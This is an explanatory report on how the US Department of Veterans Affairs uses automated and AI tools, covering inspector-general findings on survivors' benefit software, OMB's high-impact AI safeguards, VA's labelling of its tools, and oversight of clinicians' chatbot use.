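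The evidence supported most of the grants. The paperwork was much worse.

| Problem | Claims in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all grants |
|---|---|---|
| Decision didn't list the evidence properly | 160 | 8,119 |
| Decision lacked the long explanation VBA's manual required | 159 | 8,107 |
| Letter didn't list the evidence properly | 145 | 7,166 |
| Letter left out findings in the survivor's favor | 145 | 7,166 |
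| Internal summary sheet was in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
| Payment was wrong | 9 | 418 |

OIG reported that at least 8,000 grants had a legal or procedural deficiency. Some deficiencies were trivial, such as the order of items on an internal sheet. But the total doesn't depend on these, because every decision in the sample failed to list the evidence properly, and federal law requires VA to summarise it. OIG did not examine comparable decisions by staff, so the review can't show whether staff wrote better letters.

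The payment figures are also lower limits. OIG reported that at least 2 percent of grants, or about 190, had payment errors, totaling at least $2.7 million. Its central estimates were about 5 percent of grants, or 418, and $6.7 million. The sample contained only nine such errors, so the 90 percent confidence interval for the dollar total is wide, from $1.6 million to $11.8 million.

The $2.7 million includes both underpayments and overpayments, although news reports described it as overpayments. In some cases the software set the wrong start date or left out extra money for a caregiver's help. In others it paid without verifying the claimant's eligibility, or granted a claim for a death unrelated to military service.

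Hillan Sosa and others have warned that the software may also be rejecting valid claims. The review provides little evidence either way, because inspectors sampled only granted claims, and claims that the software can't grant go to employees for a decision. However, the 2025 review did find automated denials of valid transport costs in burial claims.

### Two conditions called hypertension

OIG's main example of a wrong grant concerned a veteran who died in 2023 of acute respiratory failure and chronic lung disease. The death certificate also listed heart failure and pulmonary hypertension as contributing conditions (Lostritto, 2026, *VA Computer System Paid Out Millions in Improper DIC Benefits*). VA had not linked any of these conditions to the veteran's service, but it had already accepted that link for the veteran's ordinary hypertension.

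Pulmonary hypertension is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, a different condition from ordinary high blood pressure. The software apparently treated the two as the same and granted the claim on the basis that a service-connected disability had contributed to the death. Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims*, reports that the approval came two days after the family applied and that the payments totaled $22,692.

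Linking the two conditions would have required a medical opinion. An employee who noticed the difference could have asked for one, and the doctor might or might not have found a connection. So the example shows that VA paid without the evidence it needed, but not that service played no part in the death.

A tired rater could make the same mistake once, but the software would presumably repeat it whenever a veteran with service-connected hypertension had pulmonary hypertension on the death certificate, and no employee would see the case.

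Survivors who receive benefits by mistake may later lose a monthly income they had planned around. Hillan Sosa said VA might propose ending the payments, and the family would then have a limited time to ask for a hearing. She thought VA was unlikely to demand repayment of money it had paid because of its own error. Lostritto, a lawyer who represents veterans, explains that VA can't create a debt for past payments if the error was entirely its own and the survivor neither knew nor should have known about it.

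### What was missing from the letters

Federal law requires VA's notice of a decision to summarize the evidence and identify any findings in the claimant's favor. For example, VA might find that the veteran's death was connected to service or that the claimant is an eligible spouse. Later decision-makers at VA must accept these findings unless there is a clear and unmistakable error.

The automated letters had a section called "Findings of Facts", but it usually referred the survivor to a generic attachment about the legal criteria. The missing findings may not matter to a survivor who has just been granted benefits, but they matter more if VA later questions the award, because the survivor may not know which facts VA has already accepted.

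A defective notice may matter more to survivors whose claims are denied. Hillan Sosa told Public Radio East that if a denial letter leaves out a required item, the decision isn't final and the claim is still pending. A survivor could then ask for a proper decision, appeal if necessary, and keep the original claim date, which could mean more back pay. The software doesn't deny monthly benefits, so her advice would mainly help people whose claims were denied by employees in similarly incomplete letters.

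The evidence lists were vague too. A typical automated letter listed items such as "The application" and "Proof of the Veteran's death" without the form number or the date VA received them, which can affect when the benefit should start. Often the decision did not list the documents used to confirm that the claimant was the veteran's spouse.

### Why VBA's checks missed the defects

VBA already knew about the evidence lists because one of its analysts had reported in VA's defect-tracking system in April 2020 that automated decisions on death benefits listed only the death certificate. The Pension and Fiduciary Service took no action, reasoning that the decision would list the death certificate and the letter would list the application, so together they would satisfy the law. VBA closed the report the same month.

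That answer might have been enough for a claim in which the software used only those two documents, but it didn't cover evidence of a marriage or the details that VBA's manual required. In March 2025, almost five years after the analyst's report, staff agreed with OIG's findings about the evidence.

Later quality checks were unlikely to reopen the question. The Pension and Fiduciary Service used different checklists for claims decided by employees and automated claims. Reviewers of employees' work checked whether the decision fully summarized the evidence and whether staff had developed and researched the claim properly. Reviewers of automated claims checked whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its requirements and made the right decision on the benefit. They didn't check for favorable findings or assess the list of evidence thoroughly.

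VBA defended having separate checklists by arguing that those for staff are meant to catch variation between people, which doesn't occur in software that follows set requirements. This is a sensible reason to drop some questions, but it doesn't address mistakes the software makes every time. If no rule requires the software to include favorable findings, a reviewer who checks the software against its rules will find nothing wrong, even though every letter is incomplete.

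VBA also reviewed the software after updates and when it noticed a trend. Neither kind of review led to a recommendation for improving the automation during the year OIG examined. Reviewers had found the main faults in burial automation, but nobody had asked the reviewers of monthly benefits to look for the main faults there.

Scott Hope of Disabled American Veterans told Nieberg that he supports rules-based automation but expects people to become complacent about it. If software decided 2,000 claims a day where people could do 100, he said, the resources for checking would have to grow as well. More checking would help catch rare payment errors, but it would have made little difference to the letters, because a reviewer with the right checklist would have found the problem in any handful of them.

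After hearing OIG's preliminary findings in March 2025, VBA removed the requirement for a long explanation from its manual, for both automated and staff decisions, so the software's short explanations no longer counted as a defect. The change was defensible, because employees often wrote short explanations too and OIG agreed that these can be adequate. But employees must still add detail when a case needs it, and OIG found that the software can't identify those cases.

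Inspectors also checked 20 automated decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors in the decisions and letters. By then, the VA secretary had announced that the department would expand automation for these claims.

### What Congress asked for and what VA told it

In May 2022, Representative Mike Bost of Illinois told the House that VA had started several automation projects without a clear plan or measurable goals. His bill, included in the Congressional Record's *Department of Veterans Affairs Principles of Benefits Automation Act* (2022), set out nine principles. Bost supported more automation but said employees should always make the final decision to grant a benefit.

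The PACT Act, passed that August, included nearly the same principles. Four of them bear directly on pension automation:

- Automation should increase the speed and accuracy of decisions.
- Automation of claims analysis or decisions should not be end-to-end or lack human intermediation.
- VA employees should continue to decide whether to approve claims and grant benefits.
- Automation should not reduce claimants' due process rights or VA's duty to assist and notify them.

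The act also required VA to explain to Congress how it would incorporate the principles into a five-year technology plan. VA's *PACT Act 701(b) 5-Year IT Modernization Plan* (2023) describes software that proposes a decision for a claims processor to review. It mentions that VA automatically pays some burial benefits when it learns of a death, and that VA made more than 19,700 burial payments within a day in fiscal year 2021. It also lists Pension Automation in a table of computer systems. But OIG found that neither the plan nor a supplement VA sent in December 2024 disclosed that software was granting monthly death benefits without human involvement.

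VBA replied that it had asked VA's lawyers about this before the act passed. The lawyers advised on 3 August 2022 that the principles were aspirational, because Congress had written "should" and not "must", and that the act wouldn't stop VA from paying certain survivors automatically. VBA added that it had been making end-to-end grants to one group of survivors since 2014, through a process that Congress later wrote into law. That law lets VA pay some survivors who haven't filed a formal claim.

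The lawyers' reading is plausible. Bost's bill had presented the same principles as the "sense of Congress", a phrase lawmakers use to express a view without creating a binding rule. Automatic grants also have a decent practical case when the evidence is simple, because a widow or widower gets the money sooner and an employee's review might add little.

Even under this reading, the lawyers accepted that VA had to describe how it intended to incorporate the principles. If VA believed that end-to-end grants were compatible with them, VA should have explained why in the plan, and it did not. The duty to send survivors a proper notice doesn't depend on the PACT Act's wording, because a separate law already required it.

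Public statements have added to the confusion. GovCIO Media's *VA Modernization Effort Dramatically Cuts Benefits Claims Backlog* reports that Orifici, a VA official, emphasised that human staff decide all claims. Orifici was describing VA's tools for disability compensation, and the statement fits what VA says about that benefit, but it is wrong about survivors' benefits.

### VBA's reply and the new platform

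OIG recommended that VBA fix and monitor the automation, revise the checklist, and consult VA's lawyers about whether the plan complied with the PACT Act. VBA agreed only in part with the first recommendation. In its formal reply of March 2026, it said that automated decisions on service-connected deaths "comply with all legal requirements". It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favorable findings and lets VA put them in either the decision or the letter.

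That position is hard to reconcile with what VBA's staff had told inspectors. In March 2025 they agreed with the findings about evidence, and in May 2025 they agreed that the notices did not properly give favorable findings. Being free to choose between two documents also doesn't help if neither contains the information.

VBA also objected to the sampling, saying OIG hadn't explained how it determined that hypertension claims were more prone to error. OIG replied that it had made no such finding. It said it had sampled extra hypertension claims to test an early suspicion, and that VBA had seen the method at the start without objecting.

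VBA's question was still a useful one, and OIG's published totals contain enough to answer it. There were far fewer hypertension claims overall, so each one in the sample represented about 12 grants, while each of the others represented about 89. The only split of the nine payment errors that produces OIG's estimate of 418 is five in the hypertension sample and four in the other:

(5 × 12.4) + (4 × 89.1) ≈ 418

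Five errors in 80 claims is practically the same rate as four in 80, so the sample gives no good reason to think that hypertension claims were more prone to payment errors. VBA should fix the rule that confused the two conditions, but most of the payment errors would probably remain.

VBA accepted the second recommendation but insisted that the two checklists would never be identical. OIG answered that it was asking only for a checklist that could detect unlawful decisions and notices, not for identical lists. VBA accepted the third recommendation in principle and said it had consulted the lawyers again.

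VBA planned to move the software to a new platform, Smart Pension Automation, in April 2026 and make the corrections afterward. These would add the dates when VA received the evidence, improve the explanations and update the favorable findings. VBA set a target date of 31 October 2026. The corrections matter more than the move because changing platforms won't add a missing requirement unless someone writes the new rule.

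On 8 July 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General closed the recommendations on the checklist and the legal consultation. The recommendation to fix the automation was still open in late August.

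## The legal test for high-impact AI

Federal agencies have to stop using some AI tools if they can't document minimum safeguards for them. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out these safeguards in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum usually known by its number, M-25-21. They apply only to "high-impact AI", and each agency decides which of its own tools qualify.

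### What counts as high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including people's civil rights, access to government services, and health and safety. A tool that meets this test is high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. Vought doesn't define "principal basis", but explains in a footnote that AI can play a part in a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it.

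The REACH VET score alone determines who goes on the monthly list, so it is a principal basis for offering outreach. It has much less influence on the treatment that follows, which a clinician chooses.

The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. In health care, these include patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. In benefits, they include deciding claims, checking whether people are still eligible and detecting fraud. But the presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an agency can avoid it by concluding that its tool doesn't serve as one. An official who decides that a listed use isn't high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can overrule that decision and must show OMB the paperwork on request.

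OMB's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. The software that grants survivors' benefits by such rules therefore probably falls outside the memorandum, although any machine learning that reads the death certificates would be covered. This is odd, because the benefits software has no human decision-maker, while ADS, which uses some machine learning, does. VA says its fraud-screening software is "not an AI tool," which would put it outside the memorandum too, even though fraud detection is on OMB's list.

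Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the safeguards or safely stop using the tool. A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular tool after a written risk assessment. The officer must find that meeting the requirement would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. For example, VA might argue that suspending a suicide flag over a missing document would leave veterans without outreach. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification by the April deadline.

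Pilots limited in scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable and let people opt out when possible.

Memorandum M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a veteran cannot rely on it to make VA test a model, though they can rely on the law that requires a proper decision letter.

### What changed from 2024

M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which had two overlapping labels, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting".

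| | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| When the presumption applies to a listed use | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI is a principal basis for the decision |
| Who can exempt a listed use | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Human review after launch | At least once a year and after significant changes | Periodic, where feasible |
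| Accuracy across demographic groups | Agency must test for significant disparities and reduce harmful ones | Agency must describe how it will address expected harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Notice of an adverse decision involving AI | Required | Not among the minimum practices |
| Choice of a human alternative | Required where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |

The 2024 requirements on disparities, notice and opting out applied to rights-impacting AI, which included health risk assessments and benefits decisions.

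The 2024 definitions already included the phrase "principal basis", but OMB used to presume that a listed tool was covered if it significantly influenced an outcome, which is much easier to show. The 2024 list named suicide risk assessments, drug-addiction risk assessments and "flagging patients for interventions", which describes REACH VET and STORM almost exactly. The 2025 list uses the broader phrase "risk assessment".

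The 2024 rules would have required VA to check whether REACH VET's accuracy differed significantly between groups. That evidence was missing from the dispute over REACH VET and women. The requirement has since been dropped, but VA can still run the check voluntarily.

Veterans may also be less likely to learn that VA is using AI. Air Force Times reports that they may encounter it in medical care or benefits without realizing it, though a nurse asked one Navy veteran for permission before using AI.

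### The seven minimum practices

Before launch, an agency must test a high-impact tool in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. For a patient flag, this means measuring sensitivity and positive predictive value on past records. For a claims tool, staff would check its summaries against the full files before any rater relied on the summaries. VBA instead used ADS on real claims for a year before it finalized its plan for staged testing. If a vendor keeps its model secret, the agency can still submit test cases and examine the output. OMB sets no minimum score, so a suicide flag with a sensitivity of 2 percent could meet the requirement.

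The impact assessment is the most demanding of the seven requirements. The agency must state the tool's purpose and expected benefit compared with existing processes, show that the data are suitable, describe possible harms and costs, and schedule reassessments. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the tool must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it, which gives an inspector a specific person to question later. For a patient flag, VA would have to show what the flag adds to ordinary screening and whether the records are good enough for veterans who get most of their care outside VA. For a claims tool, it would have to compare the tool's results fairly with claims prepared by staff, which VBA couldn't do for its blood pressure project.

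Once the tool is in use, the agency must keep testing and reviewing it to catch changes in the software, the data or the setting. VHA would have to look for drift in a patient flag, and VBA would have to recheck a claims tool when eligibility rules change or when it adds a medical condition. The memorandum doesn't specify any interval, but Chris Macinkowicz of the Veterans of Foreign Wars told Military Times that VA should confirm its tools are still accurate after one month, six months and a year.

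Staff training must be specific to the tool and repeated periodically. Clinicians who receive a suicide flag need to know how low its positive predictive value and sensitivity are, and raters need to know which records a claims tool can't search. In its 2024 memorandum, OMB also told agencies to address automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. The 2025 version doesn't mention automation bias, though teaching raters about it would be sensible.

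The memorandum requires human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable. A clinician already decides what to do about a flagged patient, so a fail-safe might be an alert when the monthly list fails to arrive or is unusually short. A claims tool could send a case to an employee when it finds conflicting evidence. Unlike the PACT Act principles, the memorandum doesn't call for an employee to make every decision to grant benefits.

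People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal negative impacts, "when appropriate". VA can use its existing appeals system for claims, but the requirement is poorly suited to patient flags. A flagged veteran can decline the outreach or ask staff to correct a record, whereas a veteran the model missed has no decision to appeal.

Finally, staff and the public must be able to give feedback, where appropriate, and the agency must use it in its decisions about the tool. Clinicians could report flags that seem wrong, raters could report evidence that a summary left out, and veterans' groups could suggest missing risk factors, as Disabled American Veterans did with REACH VET. But collecting such reports isn't enough, as VBA's handling of the 2020 report on survivors' evidence lists showed.

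### How VA labels its tools

Besides the 215 high-impact entries, VA's 2025 inventory has 152 that VA classified as not high-impact, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026).

| Tool | What it does | High-impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient AI Scribe | Listens to medical visits and drafts notes | Yes |
| Summarization of Clinical Data | Summarizes clinical information | Yes |
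| TERA Memorandum Automation | Pre-fills memos on toxic exposure for claims processors | Yes |
| VA.gov chatbot | Helps veterans find information and services | Yes |
| VA GPT and Copilot Chat | Answer staff prompts, including requests to draft clinical notes | No |

REACH VET and STORM should be among the 215. They are patient risk assessments, which OMB presumes are high-impact, and VA placed none of its tools in OMB's category for exceptions to that presumption. ADS is less clear-cut because VBA has long argued that the rater decides the claim. But VA labeled the toxic-exposure tool high-impact even though it doesn't decide claims either, so it would be hard to justify treating ADS differently.

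VA OIG found that VA has also applied the safeguards to the note-writing tool while still piloting it. About 4,000 staff were using the tool (GovCIO Media, *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise*). Robles reported in September 2026 that VA was seeking to expand its use through a department-wide contract (*VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*). VA won't be able to rely on the pilot exemption after that expansion.

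It is harder to establish which safeguards are in place. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts the answers in OMB's combined file for all 445 high-impact federal uses, almost half of which are VA's.

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
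| Staff training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Human fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Public consultation | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |

The tally doesn't cover waivers, which agencies publish separately. It also doesn't break the answers down by agency, but only 127 entries in total gave any answer about testing, so at least 88 of VA's 215 high-impact entries gave none.

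OMB requires these answers only for fully deployed tools, so a blank doesn't prove that VA skipped the work. MeriTalk counted 138 deployed uses at VA, so VA didn't have to answer for at least 77 of its high-impact entries.

VA says it has complied. Its press secretary told Military Times that every high-impact system must complete an impact assessment and a risk mitigation plan before use, and that VA discontinues any tool it can't bring into compliance. FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* also lists VA among the agencies that met the April deadline.

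The combined file is hard to reconcile with this. If 59 percent of VA's deployed tools are high-impact, the same share as in its whole inventory, about 80 should have had a completed assessment. The entire government reported 37. Most likely, many of VA's answers date from the original January inventory and VA finished the assessments later, but the public can't confirm that from these totals.

Even complete answers would reveal little about how well the tools work, because agencies use OMB's form to report whether they tested a tool but not what the test found. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that VA's 2024 entries had described its protections for veterans in more detail. She was therefore less confident that VA was taking the same care, though she accepted that it might be.

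### The trouble with self-classification

Agencies decide whether to label their own AI uses high-impact, and the label brings them extra work. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026) reports that agencies had excluded from the label 110 uses that OMB's list presumes to be high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, said many agencies justified this by saying that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow".

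Friedler thinks the phrase could confuse some officials and give others a loophole, because AI often informs a person who then makes the decision. She would ask whether the tool is part of the decision-making process. That test is easier to apply, but it would probably also cover many minor tools, such as a program that sorts documents in a claim file.

Agencies apply the test differently. The Department of Health and Human Services labels two of its 447 AI uses high-impact, while VA labels 215 of 367. Differences in the two departments' work seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some agencies removed the label from tools around the April deadline. FedScoop (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security posted its safeguards months late and changed the deployment status of some tools. A change in status can also affect what an agency has to report.

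Because VA uses the label generously, the narrow definition is probably a smaller problem than the way VA seems to assign the label, which is by a tool's official purpose rather than by how staff use it. VA labels a dedicated tool for summarizing clinical data high-impact but not the general-purpose chatbots that clinicians use for similar work, a choice OIG has disputed. VBA could have the same problem with ADS. A summary is officially only an aid, but if a rater decides a claim from the summary alone, it becomes the principal basis for that decision.

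The definition also handles missed cases poorly. Vought's own description of AI risk includes tools that only inform a decision and tools that silently decline to act. Failing to flag someone is an example of silently declining to act, but a test based on decisions directs attention to the people the software selected rather than those it missed.

Serious arguments support the lighter approach. In a statement published by the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement for a widening gap in the government's adoption of AI. Delay can also hurt veterans if a useful tool goes unused while they wait for money or care. And because AI specialists are scarce, assessing low-risk tools leaves them less time to check a suicide-risk model.

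The change was also smaller than the administration's language about bureaucracy suggests. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasizes how much carried over. The ACLU (2025) published an email that Charles Worthington, then VA's chief technology officer, sent colleagues the day after Vought signed the memorandum. He wrote that the memorandum kept many of the same requirements, "but slimmed down", and that overall VA should keep doing what it was doing.

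The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the 2025 approach as more flexible and agency-driven. The argument against that flexibility is that an agency can misjudge its own software, even in good faith. At VA, VBA's own checks missed the main faults that OIG found in ADS summaries and survivors' letters. OMB could reduce this risk without restoring the whole 2024 memorandum, for example by requiring agencies to publish test results and having outsiders review a sample of the tools that agencies did not label high-impact.

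### The European law and GAO's framework

The European Union's AI Act also uses a list, but it is binding law backed by fines. Its high-risk uses include deciding eligibility for essential public benefits and services, and triaging patients in emergency care. A claims tool like ADS could well fall under the benefits category. A monthly suicide flag is not emergency triage, so it might be covered only under another heading, such as the rules for medical devices. Developers in Europe also make the initial judgment about their own systems, and they can exclude a listed system that doesn't materially influence decisions. But they can't use that exception for a system that profiles individuals, so it is harder to exclude a personal risk score on the grounds that it only informs someone. The EU has postponed the duties for these listed uses to December 2027.

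GAO's 2021 AI accountability framework goes further than OMB on evidence. It gives auditors questions to ask and procedures to follow on governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO officials told Military Times that an agency should keep a paper trail that an independent third party can follow.

GAO said agencies should track measures such as error rates and set thresholds for correcting or retiring a system. Under M-25-21, an agency must have a plan to stop using a high-impact tool that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but the agency chooses the level. If VA followed GAO's advice for REACH VET, it would decide in advance how low sensitivity could fall before it had to retrain the model. An auditor could then check whether VA had done so.

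Agencies do not have to adopt the framework. When GAO (2025) summarized its key AI practices for Congress that September, VA had still not implemented a GAO recommendation to update its AI inventory, or 26 others on managing its information technology.

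## General-purpose chatbots in veterans' clinical care

VHA clinicians can use two general-purpose chatbots to write about patients: VA GPT, which VA built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a commercial product that VA provides to all its staff. VA has not labeled either one high-impact. OIG reviewed their clinical use in 2025 and 2026 and found that VA couldn't measure that use, couldn't tell which records had been written with the chatbots' help, and had no standard process for managing the risks. The inspectors worked from documents and interviews with leaders. They reported no error rate for either chatbot and no case of an injured patient, so their findings are evidence of weak oversight but don't establish how safe the chatbots are.

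### From a prompt to the patient's record

Suppose a doctor has a transcript of a visit with a veteran who has diabetes. The doctor pastes it into the chat window and types a prompt, perhaps asking for a note covering the symptoms, examination, diagnosis and plan. The chatbot returns a draft, which the doctor reads, corrects and copies into the electronic health record. Before the next visit, the doctor might paste in several old notes and ask for a summary.

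Researchers call this document-grounded generation because the chatbot writes from material the user supplies, and not only from what the model learned in training. Everything in the draft should have a source in the transcript or the notes, which in principle makes it easy to check, but the doctor still has to compare the draft with that source material to find what the chatbot has invented or left out.

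When OIG did its review, neither chatbot could search the web, so their general medical knowledge was out of date. This matters more for a question about a new drug than for a summary of last week's visit. VHA has since reported that Copilot Chat can search the web.

VA gave clinicians general help with the chatbots, such as tip sheets, online presentations and libraries of prompts shared by colleagues. VA did not vet the prompts or check their output. VHA's guidance on appropriate clinical use of VA GPT was still a draft. One of VA's AI leaders told inspectors that the chatbots "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions."

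VA has a purpose-built tool, Ambient AI Scribe, that drafts clinical notes in real time during appointments (Orlando VA Health Care System, 2026). Clinicians don't have to write a prompt because the developer has already set the instructions.

### What inspectors could find out

VA OIG opened its review on 14 October 2025. Six days later a government shutdown stopped the work until mid-November. By 10 December the inspectors had enough information to issue an early warning, which OIG published on 15 January 2026, before the full report.

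VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. VA's chief AI officer and the acting director of the National AI Institute, a VHA office with three staff, were driving VHA's health care AI work through an informal collaboration. The AI leaders had not coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the chatbots for clinical use.

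The center's AI lead told inspectors that patient safety staff should be involved, "even for awareness". The center had met once with VHA's Digital Health Office about AI, but its other attempts to make contact had not led to a joint working group. Other parts of VHA could develop or buy AI tools without formal approval from either AI team.

OIG finished its interviews in early February and published the full report on 11 June 2026. The report added limited evidence about how staff use the chatbots, because VA cannot measure how widely clinicians use them for care or documentation. VA GPT has more than 95,000 users, but that count includes staff of every kind and doesn't show how many of them put its text into patients' records.

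As a rough sign of interest, inspectors counted active users on two internal discussion sites about AI over 90 days and found 10,997 on one and 4,835 on the other. Some news outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chatbots. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), that number doesn't appear in the inspectors' report and probably came from adding the two user counts. The sum could count the same person twice, and people who visit a discussion site don't necessarily use a chatbot on patients' notes.

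The best evidence of clinical use came from an app that two VHA employees built to let colleagues share prompts. Inspectors judged 79 of its 135 prompts to be clinical.

| Purpose of the prompt | Number |
|---|---|
| Drafting clinical notes | 56 |
| Summarizing a patient's care | 17 |
| Another clinical purpose | 6 |
| Not clinical | 56 |
| Total | 135 |

OIG treats these prompts as a sample of everything VA staff write, but the sample isn't random. People who share prompts are probably more enthusiastic than the average user, and one doctor might have used a given prompt once, or hundreds might use it every day. So the 79 prompts don't establish that 59 percent of chatbot use is clinical. Still, staff were writing instructions for clinical notes and sharing them with colleagues on a site that VA's own AI office hosted, where VA's leaders could have read them.

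### No mention of AI in the incident system

Inspectors also searched VHA's incident reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI.

An empty result offers little reassurance, because staff had little prompting to mention a chatbot when one contributed to an incident. The system's list of causes had no entry for AI. In 2025, the National Center for Patient Safety asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, to add one, but the request had not led to a formal decision. The center's AI lead explained that a patient safety manager may classify a report by what happened to the patient and never record that a chatbot was involved.

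Often the manager wouldn't know that a chatbot was involved, because VA cannot identify records that staff created with AI, and a chatbot's paragraph looks like any other once a clinician has pasted it into the record. For example, a chatbot might leave a drug allergy out of a summary, and months later a second doctor might rely on that summary and prescribe the drug. If the patient had a reaction, it would be reported as a medication error. The second doctor might not know that software wrote the summary, and the clinician who pasted it in might not remember.

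Reading more reports wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose chatbots contributed to a hypothetical 100 of the 180,000 incidents in a year, or one in 1,800. If investigators traced 1,000 randomly chosen reports back to their origins, they would more likely than not find no case involving a chatbot.

VBA could at least search for the burial claims affected by an outdated rule in its rules-based software. But if VHA discovered that a popular chatbot prompt tended to leave out allergies, it couldn't find the notes that clinicians had written with it.

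Marking AI-written text would help, but it is harder to do with the chatbots than with the scribe. The scribe connects to the electronic health record, according to ExecutiveBiz, so the record could in principle log which notes began as its drafts. A clinician who copies text from a chat window would probably have to add the mark by hand. Clinicians also edit drafts, sometimes heavily, and a mark wouldn't show which sentences came from the chatbot.

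### Search engine or scribe

VA's AI leaders told inspectors that using the chatbots was like using a search engine, and emphasized that individual users were responsible. The comparison is partly right. A doctor who looks up a drug online has to decide whether to trust the page, and hospitals don't test a search engine on every question their staff might ask. The uses of a general-purpose chatbot are similarly open-ended, and most, such as drafting an email, pose no danger to patients.

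VA OIG called the analogy between chatbots and search engines flawed. A search engine finds links to websites, whereas a chatbot turns its sources into new content, such as a visit note based on a transcript. This difference affects how easily a doctor can check the result. Someone who follows a link can see who wrote the page and when. A draft note mixes what the patient said with what the chatbot inferred, all in the doctor's professional style, and the doctor can tell them apart only by checking the transcript. The analogy was also odd because the tools couldn't search the web at the time.

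OIG's stronger argument was that VA had been inconsistent. Since 2024, VA has treated Ambient AI Scribe as a tool that needs safeguards, but most of the clinical chatbot prompts in the sharing app were for similar work.

| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | The conversation during the visit | Whatever the clinician pastes in |
| Instructions | Developer sets and adjusts them | Clinician writes them or borrows a colleague's |
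| VA's label | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| Testing before clinical use | Required | Not required |
| Checks on output | Clinicians' feedback and a national audit | No central review |

The last row draws on Becker's Hospital Review's *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed*, which gives the account of Abridge, one of the scribe's suppliers. Clinicians can rate a note or comment on it, and Abridge and VA's contract team use the comments to adjust how the software writes. Separately, a national VA team audits a sample of notes. Abridge has a commercial interest in describing these checks favorably, but a clinician who found the same mistake in a VA GPT draft would have had no comparable process for reporting it.

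Clinicians read both the chatbot's drafts and the scribe's before using them, so that review doesn't justify VA's treating the two tools differently. If anything, the chatbots need more testing, because clinicians write the prompts and may word them badly.

The comparison doesn't settle which label is right, though. A visit note mostly records decisions the doctor has already made, so VA could argue that neither tool is a principal basis for a decision and that it has been overcautious about the scribe. That argument is weaker after the day of the visit, when other clinicians will treat the patient partly on the basis of the note. It is also weaker for the 17 summary prompts, because a doctor may ask for a summary to decide what to do next.

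Whether a chatbot counts as high-impact depends heavily on how it is used, as OIG's own methods illustrate. Its inspectors used Copilot Chat during this review to go through interview transcripts, documents and questionnaire responses. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reported this practice in September. OIG says this use isn't high-impact because its health care inspectors don't use AI as the principal basis for decisions, an argument VA could also make about many of its staff.

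But OIG's inspectors used standardized prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, and they checked the output against the original documents. VA had not given its clinicians any vetted prompts, and it had no process for finding out whether they checked the output. The precautions OIG took with interview transcripts would be a reasonable minimum for patients' notes.

### The case for fast access

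VA leaders told inspectors they had put rapid access to the chatbots ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to minimize unnecessary bureaucratic oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level."

In a 2025 memorandum, OMB told agencies to remove unnecessary requirements that inhibit innovation, and OIG accepted that the leader's view was consistent with that instruction.

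Kimberly McManus, VA's acting chief AI officer, said some employees had saved up to six hours a week with general-purpose AI tools, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care*. McManus added that "there is risk of not deploying technology." A doctor who spends less time typing can see more patients or pay closer attention to the one in the room. Approved chatbots probably also make staff less likely to paste veterans' details into public chatbots that VA doesn't control.

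The six-hour figure is the top of a range for some employees and may not relate to clinical notes at all. It doesn't measure how much time clinicians saved after subtracting the time they spent checking drafts. As with VBA's evidence summaries, much of the saving could come from checking less.

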